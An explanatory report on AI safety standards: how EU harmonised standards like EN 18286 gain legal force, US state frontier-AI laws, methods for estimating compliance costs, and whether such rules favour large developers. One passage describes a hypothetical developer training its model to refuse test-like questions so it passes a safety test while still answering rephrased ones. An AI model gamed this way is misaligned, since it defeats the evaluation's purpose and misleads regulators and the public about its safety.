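# Compliance burden, regulatory capture and gaming in AI safety standards, and how to assess them before adoption

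## What AI safety standards are and how they come into force

An AI safety standard is any rule or specification for how companies should build, test, document or release artificial intelligence safely. The term covers laws, engineering documents, codes that regulators endorse, and companies' public promises. Nearly all are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The United States Congress has passed no comparable law, but the states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 by July 2026, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Three states, California, New York and Illinois, now have laws on severe risks from the most capable models.

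A standard of this sort can lead to three problems its drafters did not want. Compliance burden is spending that companies would not otherwise have made and that buys little safety. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated companies bend the standard, or the regulator that enforces it, to their own interest. Gaming occurs when a company satisfies the standard's wording while defeating its purpose. How exposed a standard is to each problem depends a good deal on what kind of standard it is, who drafted it and whom it covers.

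### Four kinds of standard

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or a court can punish a breach. However, statutes on AI tend to be vague about method. The AI Act's obligations describe outcomes and processes but don't specify how to design a system, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A law may require a company to manage risk, for example, without specifying how its engineers should do it.

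Technical standards specify requirements, test methods and paperwork in enough detail for an auditor to check compliance. Engineers and other specialists write them inside standards bodies, such as the European committees CEN and CENELEC. The standards are voluntary in themselves, but a law can attach consequences to following them.

A code of practice is more closely tied to the regulator. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT), and the EU published it in July 2025, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Signing is optional, and companies that sign use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. One commitment shows how detailed the code is. As the European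 Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets it, a company has to assign four separate responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

No regulator enforces industry commitments, so a company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. For example, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these commitments with eight other frameworks. All nine call for a company to publish its own safety framework, a document on how it identifies and manages severe risks from its models.

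The four are less distinct than their labels suggest. CSIS found that the most demanding American bills failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. So a statute may contain little that a government decided for itself.

### How a technical standard acquires legal force

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the route under the AI Act. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it develops, documents and maintains its products. It is for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

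The process begins with a formal request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. The replacement, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It asked for objectively verifiable criteria where applicable and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep updated, records that CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline too.

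A joint committee of the two bodies, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has drafted the standards since it was set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The choice of experts affects the risk of regulatory capture, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the process. The committee's choice of verbs has legal weight, because "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex then matches the standard's clauses to the provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.

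National bodies then comment and vote on the draft in a round called the "enquiry". For the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the enquiry ran from October 2025 to January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, and announced its publication at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

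At that point EN 18286 was still only advisory in law. The Commission's task at this stage is to check a standard against the Act. EN 18286 gained legal effect when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first request.

Citation confers a "presumption of conformity". Under Article 40 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), the law presumes that a system which conforms to a cited standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, for example, it need not argue from scratch that its procedures satisfy Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The law firm CMS stresses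 that this is not automatic approval, since authorities can still ask questions and rebut the presumption. The presumption is also limited to the subject of the standard, so EN 18286 gives the company none about the accuracy of its rankings or the quality of its data. Those are matters for other standards, which JTC 21 had not finished in October 2026.

The presumption makes the wording of a standard more important. Once the standard is cited, a company that meets even a weakly worded clause is presumed to comply with the law until an authority shows otherwise. Much of the law's practical content is therefore in a document that no legislature voted on. The main safeguard is the Commission's own review, and its effectiveness depends on the people who carry it out.

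In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose recitals (on EUR-Lex) cite delays in the standards. Most high-risk rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC also decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote. This saves months but removes a round of scrutiny.

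By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It directs their developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### What the rules for the most capable models require

A law about the most capable AI models commonly identifies them by a threshold, a number above which a duty applies. The number is usually training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. FLOP in this sense is a total, not a rate, although CSIS describes the unit as operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would take about twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

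The EU has two sets of rules for general-purpose AI models. Every provider must prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model about the model's abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models can be exempt from some of this paperwork. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates it. Its provider must also evaluate it, test it adversarially (systematically try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

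These duties began to apply in August 2025, with a grace period for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them and impose fines on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about safety and security and others about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean a company has broken the law.

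All three American state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. They also address fewer kinds of harm, concentrating on catastrophe, while the EU regime extends to risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes California's definition of catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

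California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A company that trains a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier and much heavier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no side on any particular bill.

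New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same template. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state has since amended it. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those in California's and New York's laws, but it adds stronger protection for whistleblowers inside companies and a bar on local AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike the other two laws, it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. California's legislators added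 a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's legislators also passed an audit requirement but later dropped it.

Under the Illinois law, auditors check only whether a company has complied with its own safety framework, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains. A company that promises little and keeps its promise should therefore pass, unless another part of the law requires more. A federal law, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, may yet replace all three laws.

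### Burden, capture and gaming in a single rule

The three problems are easier to see in an invented one-sentence statute than in a real one, which runs to many pages. Suppose the statute requires that every model trained with more than X amount of compute be tested and the result published. The test costs $1 million and checks whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Compliance burden is clearest when a small laboratory has to pay $1 million because its weather model exceeds X. The model predicts rainfall from air pressure and can't answer questions about viruses, so the payment makes nobody safer.

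Someone also has to design the test. If the regulator lacks the expertise, the largest laboratory might lend its engineers. That isn't wrong in itself, since they probably know more about the subject than anyone else. But they might make the standard too weak by writing a test that their own models already pass and that misses those models' worst faults. Or they might make it too burdensome by writing a test so elaborate that only a company of their size can afford to run it. Both are regulatory capture, because the industry has moved the rule away from the public interest and towards its own.

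Another developer games the test rather than changing it. It collects questions that resemble those in the test and trains its model to refuse them. The model passes, but it still answers the same questions when a user rephrases them.

If every model above a given threshold passes a safety test, the models may be safe, the test may be too easy, or the developers may have tuned their models to the test. The published results would look the same in all three cases, so outsiders can have trouble telling which explanation applies.

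Some of the burden the rule imposes is intended. Suppose a company has built a powerful chatbot and planned to release it without a test. The rule makes it spend $1 million and wait a month. This is a burden, but the legislature passed the rule precisely so that companies in this position would pay for a test and wait for the result. Arguing that the safety is not worth the money is an objection to the policy itself, and it needs different evidence from a complaint about the weather model, which the legislature never had in mind. Legislators' intentions can be hard to infer, but the text of a law often reveals some of them. California's $500 million threshold suggests that its legislators did not want small developers to bear the full burden, so if small developers ended up bearing it anyway, that effect would be unintended.

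Measuring any of these effects requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the standard. If the chatbot company would have spent $900,000 on the same test anyway, the rule has cost it $100,000, not $1 million. The baseline can also change after a law passes. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks before California required any, which suggests that SB 53 added little to their costs at first. But if competition tightens and a company would otherwise have abandoned its voluntary promise, the same legal duty then costs it more and does more for safety.

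## Compliance burden and how it is calculated

Estimates of compliance burden count everything a company spends because of a standard beyond what it would have spent anyway, whether or not the extra spending improves safety, so a high estimate doesn't by itself show that a rule is bad. Much of the disagreement over published estimates comes from different guesses about that baseline, which nobody can observe, and about how many companies a rule covers.

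### What counts as a cost

Paperwork is the easiest compliance cost to see. A company pays its employees for the hours they spend on reports, notices and records. Changing the product itself can cost much more. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites estimates that quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel in nuclear power plants. An outside audit costs the auditor's fee plus the time employees spend answering the auditor's questions.

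Delay costs a company the income it would have earned while it waits. According to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single technical standard, and CEN and CENELEC were considering about 35 standards for the AI Act. If the company has to hold back a product during implementation, the lost sales may exceed its spending on paperwork.

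Compliance burden can keep products off the market. One working paper that O'Keefe and Frazier cite found that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, drove about a third of available apps off Google's app store, and that consumers' gains from apps also fell by about a third. Much of that loss fell on people who would have used the apps, so it doesn't show up in any company's accounts.

Compliance costs can be one-off or recurring, and fixed or variable. A company pays one-off costs when a rule first applies and recurring costs every year after that, and confusing the two can badly distort the total. Fixed costs stay the same however much the company produces, while variable costs rise with output. For example, a frontier developer writes one safety framework however many models it releases, but it has to test each model. Fixed costs weigh more on small companies, which have fewer sales to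 spread them over.

### The Standard Cost Model

Governments often estimate paperwork with a formula known as the Standard Cost Model:

burden = (hours per task × hourly wage × times per year × number of companies) − what the companies would have spent anyway

California's assessment of its rules on automated decisions is a good case to work through because its inputs are public. The rules, part of a package under the state's privacy law, cover software that helps companies make important decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, housing or credit. The 2024 draft required a company to tell people about the software before using it, let them opt out (with some exceptions) and explain its use on request.

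*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each business would need a software developer for 4 to 6 hours a day over 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours in total. At $91.14 an hour, this would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year.

They counted only the hours needed for the "regulatory delta", the difference between the new duties and existing legal ones, instead of subtracting a baseline at the end as the formula suggests. For instance, companies already had to let consumers opt out of the sale of their data, so only the work of extending that system to automated decisions counted.

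The hours are a rough estimate because the economists had no direct data on them. They relied on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about two related sets of rules, for audits and for risk assessments.

The number of companies was just as uncertain. No database lists the businesses that the privacy law covers. Behnke and colleagues estimated 52,326, and since they didn't know how many of these used automated decisions in the relevant way, they tried three shares. Multiplying the companies by the cost per business gives these totals:

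| Share of companies covered | Number of companies | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $286 million to $429 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $572 million to $858 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1.14 billion to $1.72 billion |

Their headline figure for the first year, $835 million, is the average of these totals. The highest total is six times the lowest, mostly because the number of companies differs. They assumed that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, or $125 million to $250 million.

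A different baseline can change the total as much as a different number of companies. If other laws already required half of the 240 to 360 hours of work, the cost for 26,163 companies would fall to between $286 million and $429 million, the same as if half as many companies had to pay for the full hours.

The compliance cost also depends on the hourly rate. Rinehart's (2025) *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that many small businesses would have to hire contractors. He found a market rate of $395 an hour for front-end engineers. At that rate, the same 240 to 360 hours would cost each business $94,800 to $142,200.

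The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed its rules. The version adopted in July 2025 applies only to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* puts the new coverage at 10% of companies, or 5,233. With the original hours and wage, that change alone would cut the first-year cost to between $114 million and $172 million. The 10% is again a judgment, which the agency attributes to its "knowledge and expertise".

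The agency also corrected the baseline for yearly cybersecurity audits, another part of the package. It had assumed that an audit would take 30% fewer hours at companies that already followed a recognised security framework. Existing law required reasonable security from all companies, so the agency decided to include the saving in every company's baseline.

With these and other changes, the estimated ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Some of that fall came from lighter rules and some only from a new assumption about what companies were already doing. The projected first-year cost fell even further, by 64% according to the National Law Review (2025), but the agency had also phased in the audits over three years, which postpones costs without removing them.

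CalChamber (2024), a business lobby, argued that the original estimate was too low because it counted too few companies, and noted that it covered only wages and payments to contractors. This narrow scope is a general weakness of the Standard Cost Model. Hours and wages are a good measure of paperwork, and analysts can easily add audit fees, but the cost of delays and abandoned projects can't be calculated from an hourly rate.

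Behnke and colleagues used a separate model of the whole Californian economy to estimate indirect effects. In that model, $3.5 billion of direct costs in the first year reduced investment by $31 billion. A multiple that large depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how investors would react to lower profits, so the investment figure deserves less confidence than the direct cost figure, which is itself uncertain.

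### The 17% and €400,000 figures

People debating the EU AI Act often say that compliance adds up to 17% to the cost of an AI system, and that it costs up to €400,000 per system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still repeats both figures. They come from a 2021 study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, done to support the European Commission's impact assessment.

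In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS explained that the 17% figure is a maximum that applies only to high-risk systems, and that only a company meeting none of the requirements already would pay all of it. A company that routinely tests its systems for accuracy would pay less. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, within the Commission's range of 5% to 15%.

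CEPS suspected that someone had produced the €400,000 figure by adding two estimates from its study. CEPS had estimated that a company without a quality management system (the kind of system that EN 18286 now describes) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Adding €330,000 and €71,400 gives €401,400, which combines the top of the range for a one-off cost with a year of recurring cost. The total is also misleading as a cost per AI system, because a company can reuse the procedures it sets up for one product.

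Both numbers became widely known through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposed Act. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* reported the Center's findings that the Act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk product, about 40% of its profits.

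CEPS replied that the Center had probably multiplied 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment in Europe from 2021 to 2025. A €31 billion result implies investment of about €180 billion. If only 10% of that investment went to high-risk systems, the result would be about €3.1 billion, or €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion using the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. Subtracting the cost of what companies already did would lower these figures further.

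The Center assumed wide coverage because it counted more than a third of the economy's non-financial sectors, by value, as high-risk. CEPS answered that the proposal regulated particular uses of AI, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or determine who gets a place, but not a program that draws up the timetable.

CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right about this, since the proposal listed the uses one by one. Its 10% figure is less secure, and CEPS acknowledged that it was an assumption other researchers could reasonably challenge. The Center also left out some real costs, such as slower productivity growth and start-ups that move abroad, so correcting its arithmetic doesn't give the Act's full cost to the economy.

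Other researchers have been more cautious about economy-wide totals. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, critiques the Commission's analysis and comments on the Center's, but it concentrates on costs to a single organisation and leaves the wider economy for later. The base for calculating a percentage is also open to dispute. *The AI Act* (Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, 2022), a consultancy's study of small firms, proposes a version of the Standard Cost Model that uses the value of research and development instead of the value of the AI market. All of these estimates concern the draft Act, which legislators changed considerably before adopting it in 2024.

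### Official estimates and estimates from language models

Rinehart tried another way of checking official figures. He asked three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to play the role of a compliance officer and estimate the hours a company would need in the first year and in each later year. He used California's original rules on automated decisions, the same package's rules on risk assessments, and a reporting rule for advanced AI that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024. The first-year estimates, in hours per company, were:

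| Rule | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |
| BIS reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that official sources may systematically underestimate the burden. The estimates from Claude and Grok support this, but ChatGPT's first-year figures are mostly close to the official ones or below them. The evidence is stronger for recurring costs. California expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours in each later year, while ChatGPT's estimate was 40 to 150 hours and the other two models' estimates were 150 to 240.

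Nobody had yet measured the actual hours, so the comparison can't show which estimate is closer. A language model's estimate isn't based on experience of running a compliance department, and it may reflect industry complaints in the training data. Part of the gap may also come from different baselines, because California excluded work that existing law already required, and a model estimating the hours needed to comply might include it.

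The official BIS figure is also a weak guide to the burden per company, because that depends on how many companies the rule covers. The bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each. If the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each, not far from Claude's estimate of 1,140.

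The exercise is still useful for raising questions. If two models' estimates of the work in later years are far higher than an agency's, it would be reasonable to ask the agency which yearly tasks it left out.

Rinehart's dollar totals require more caution than his hour figures because they appear to be about ten times too high. Using California's own numbers, he puts the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But $835 million in the first year plus $125 million to $250 million in each of the next nine adds up to only about $2 billion to $3 billion, even before discounting.

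### Estimates for frontier laws

The BIS estimate is more relevant to laws on the most capable models, because the proposed rule would have required their developers to report every quarter. But the estimate is very limited. BIS gave hours but no dollar cost, and three trade groups (the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. These groups had an obvious interest in a higher number, though they also represent companies that would have had to do the work.

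The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used a draft of the Act to estimate the cost of compliance for general-purpose models as a percentage of the total investment in building one. Neither estimate applies directly to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the proposed FRONTIER Act, which impose different duties.

A rough calculation suggests that paperwork is unlikely to be the main burden of such laws for frontier developers. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. Claude's 1,140 hours of reporting, at California's rate of $91.14 an hour, would cost about $104,000, or 0.1% of that. Staff at a frontier developer earn much more, but even at ten times the rate the cost would be only about 1%. A rule that delays a release or forces changes to a model could cost far more, and the Standard Cost Model handles those costs worst.

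### Automated compliance

AI may reduce the hours in the formula. O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, expect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) to do a growing share of compliance work. An agent could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in another model, draft transparency reports and track changes in the law. If agents do this cheaply, the same rule will cost less each year. The estimated costs of the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan similarly fell well below the first projections, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

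A law that applies now imposes today's compliance costs. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do much of the compliance work at an acceptable price.

One example is a bill that fines anyone who exports certain models without authorisation. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Testing a model for this ability currently takes a lot of manual work by experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

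The trigger would bring the bill into effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test could wrongly flag at most 1% of the models outside the bill's scope and miss at most 1% of those inside it. It would have to be available to every company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that a person could review. The numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

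A trigger limits the cost for every company under the rule, whereas a compute or revenue threshold only exempts some companies. A trigger also gives software companies a reason to build compliance tools, because they know there will be a market for them.

Some compliance burdens would remain however good the automated tools became. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that certain tests need human participants and that software can't physically guard a data centre. If a rule makes a developer wait six months before distributing a model, automation can't shorten the delay.

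They also concede that the trigger's conditions would be hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. The regulator probably couldn't find that many. It could settle for weaker evidence, but it would then have little assurance that the test met the statute's 1% limit.

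An automated check can also be wrong because its information is incomplete or outdated. Marino and Lane, who believe automated compliance is inevitable, warn that such a check may pass a system that breaks the law. Some of the information comes from outside suppliers, such as training data providers, and Marino and Lane describe verifying it without direct access as an open research problem. Gathering all this information would also be a large job, so automation would replace some compliance costs with new ones.

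The most serious objection is that the rule might take effect too late. A reliable test for dangerous models may not exist before the models do, and until it does, the export bill would restrict nobody. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and say that the value of a trigger depends on whether policymakers worry more about regulating too soon or too late. The companies best able to build the test may also be the ones the bill would restrict, which would give them a reason to leave it unfinished or to tell the Secretary that it wasn't ready. Legislators could add a date on which the rule applies regardless, but if the tools were still missing by then, companies would face the full cost the trigger was meant to spare them.

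## Whether safety rules favour large developers

Opponents of AI safety standards often argue that a rule meant to restrain the largest companies will instead protect them from competition. The argument has three premises: compliance costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, small companies have to comply, and the cost is large compared with a new company's other costs, such as computing power. If all three are true, the rule keeps newcomers out and leaves more of the market to established companies.

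A rule can favour incumbents without anyone intending it to, even if they lobbied against it, so the argument is separate from the charge that some of them seek such rules on purpose. Whether the argument holds depends on the AI law in question, because its second and third premises are true of only some laws.

### How much of the cost is fixed

Suppose a standard costs every company €400,000, the much-disputed figure for the cost of compliance for one system under the EU AI Act. A company with revenue of €2 million would spend 20% of it on this, a share 10,000 times larger than the 0.002% spent by a company with revenue of €20 billion.

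Most standards also impose costs that grow with the business. If each company spends a further 1% of its revenue on testing, the totals become 21% for the small company and 1.002% for the large one. The small company's burden is then about 21 times as heavy as the large one's, a much smaller gap than under fixed costs alone.

Spending on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, seems to follow this mixed pattern. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, cites a survey in which 74% of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance. Another estimate put total spending by 500 of the world's largest companies at $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. So a very large company might spend 150 times as much as a small one, while its revenue could easily be thousands of times greater. Both figures warrant some caution because one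 comes from a seller of privacy software and the other from an association of privacy professionals.

Large companies do have some disadvantages. Regulators watch them more closely. By September 2022 they had imposed the seven largest GDPR fines on Amazon, Meta and Google, while most fines were €10,000 or less. Large companies also have older systems to refit. The founder of LaunchLemonade, an AI startup, argued in Observer in March 2026 that a new company can design its product for compliance from the start. That may be true of the engineering, but the new company still has to pay for legal advice.

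### Which companies have to comply

The second premise mostly does not hold for California's SB 53. A startup with revenue of €2 million could not afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which cost roughly $100 million in 2023, and its revenue is far below the $500 million at which the heavier duties begin. The main exception is a laboratory that has raised a lot of money from investors but sold very little. It would have to report serious incidents and publish some information about each new frontier model, but the heavier duties would not apply.

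The EU's rules cover smaller developers than California's do. Their compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so reaching it would cost about $10 million at the same price per operation, and they have no revenue threshold. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have no general exemption for small companies. A five-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to comply, although the Act allows it simpler documentation and limits its fines. The second premise is true for companies like this one.

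A fixed compute threshold can also cover less expensive training runs as computing prices fall. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $34 million after three years and $17 million after five. The law would then cover companies that its drafters thought too small to matter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the 10^26 threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems, but somebody has to raise it. SB 53's revenue threshold protects small developers from most of this effect, while the EU's rules for general-purpose models have no such threshold.

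### How exempt companies can still bear a cost

A company outside a law's scope can still pay for it through its customers, its suppliers or its investors.

When a bank buys a chatbot from a ten-person startup that is exempt from safety rules, the bank's lawyers may still ask the startup for test results, a safety framework and a promise to pay for any damage. They could ask small suppliers for less, but using the same contract for everyone is easier. The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory by requiring a company that provides a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical help they will give.

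Many small companies fine-tune a larger company's model, meaning that they train it further for their own purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be about 10^25 FLOP, far more than most startups could afford. SB 53 is less clear because it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. One could read this as making a startup a frontier developer if it fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, but a startup with revenue below $500 million would have only the lighter duties.

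Safety rules can also hurt small companies that rely on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run them. If a rule leads a large developer to stop publishing weights, the small companies lose a free input. An estimate based on hours and wages would miss that loss, because these companies fill in no forms and pay no fees. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-handling versions of Llama 3.2 from developers based in the EU. It had blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its complaint was mainly about rules on using personal data for training and had little to do with safety testing.

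Investors may also react to a rule before it applies to a company. According to the Observer article, they now ask whether an AI product can operate under EU rules and whether compliance will slow its growth. The article gives no data. For SB 53, the effect should be small. If a company must start paying $1 million a year when its revenue passes $500 million, the cost is 0.2% of revenue, and few investors would turn down a promising startup over that. They have more reason to worry when they can't tell what the law will require.

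### The dispute over SB 1047

The effect on startups was a central issue in the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator opposed the bill, warning that it would burden young companies and push AI development out of the state. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, predicted that it would harm small developers, academic researchers and open-source projects.

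The final text didn't apply to most of them, because it covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model had duties of its own only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A startup that spent $9 million on fine-tuning would not have had to write a safety protocol or pay for an audit.

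The opponents' warnings were more accurate about the first draft, from February 2024. It had no dollar threshold, and it also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As training became cheaper, a small company could have built such a model within a few years. Legislators added dollar amounts after developers complained, but some people kept arguing publicly as if the bill still had none.

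The opponents had a better case on open weights, because of the exemption for small fine-tuners. If a startup modified a covered model cheaply, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified copy. A company that published its weights would therefore have had to take reasonable care over copies it could not see. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, which removed one common objection, but the wider duty of care would still have given a cautious company a reason to keep its weights private. Because the bill was vetoed, we don't know how many companies would have done so.

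Newsom's own objection was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Meeting this objection would have meant regulating more small developers.

### Compliance costs and the cost of computing

Even for a developer that has to comply, the cost may be trivial compared with its other expenses. If a training run costs $100 million and a mandatory safety test costs $1 million, the test adds 1%, and an entrant that can raise $100 million can probably raise the extra $1 million.

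Belfield makes this case for frontier rules generally, arguing that compliance would be a small fraction of development costs and that only a few companies can afford a frontier training run anyway. He projects that the largest run possible by 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which no startup, university group or open-source project could raise. He doesn't measure compliance costs, but his claim that they would be a small fraction is very plausible for a law that mainly requires documents and tests.

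Cheaper computing would weaken Belfield's argument. If better chips reduced the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run to $5 million, the same $1 million test would add 20% to the cost. If better algorithms produced an equally capable model with much less compute, the model would fall below the threshold and the test wouldn't apply. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if frontier models no longer needed enormous amounts of concentrated computing power.

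Waiting for approval may be a more serious barrier than fees. A startup that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $15 million during a three-month wait, while an established company could cover its spending with revenue from existing products. SB 53 requires no approval before release, but Belfield suggests that governments might eventually approve individual training runs in advance and make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. Under such a system, a refusal could put a small company out of business even if the application fee was low. The claim that costs are negligible is therefore much more likely to hold for a law like SB 53 than for a licensing regime.

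Some duties on large developers save small companies money. The EU, for instance, requires developers of general-purpose models to tell other companies what the models can and can't do, which spares startups some testing of their own. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He relies partly on research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But an industry can remain competitive while its small companies lose ground to its large ones, and the GDPR is evidence against his claim about investment.

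### What happened to small companies under the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest well-studied comparison. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. Researchers have since looked for its effects on new products, market concentration and investment.

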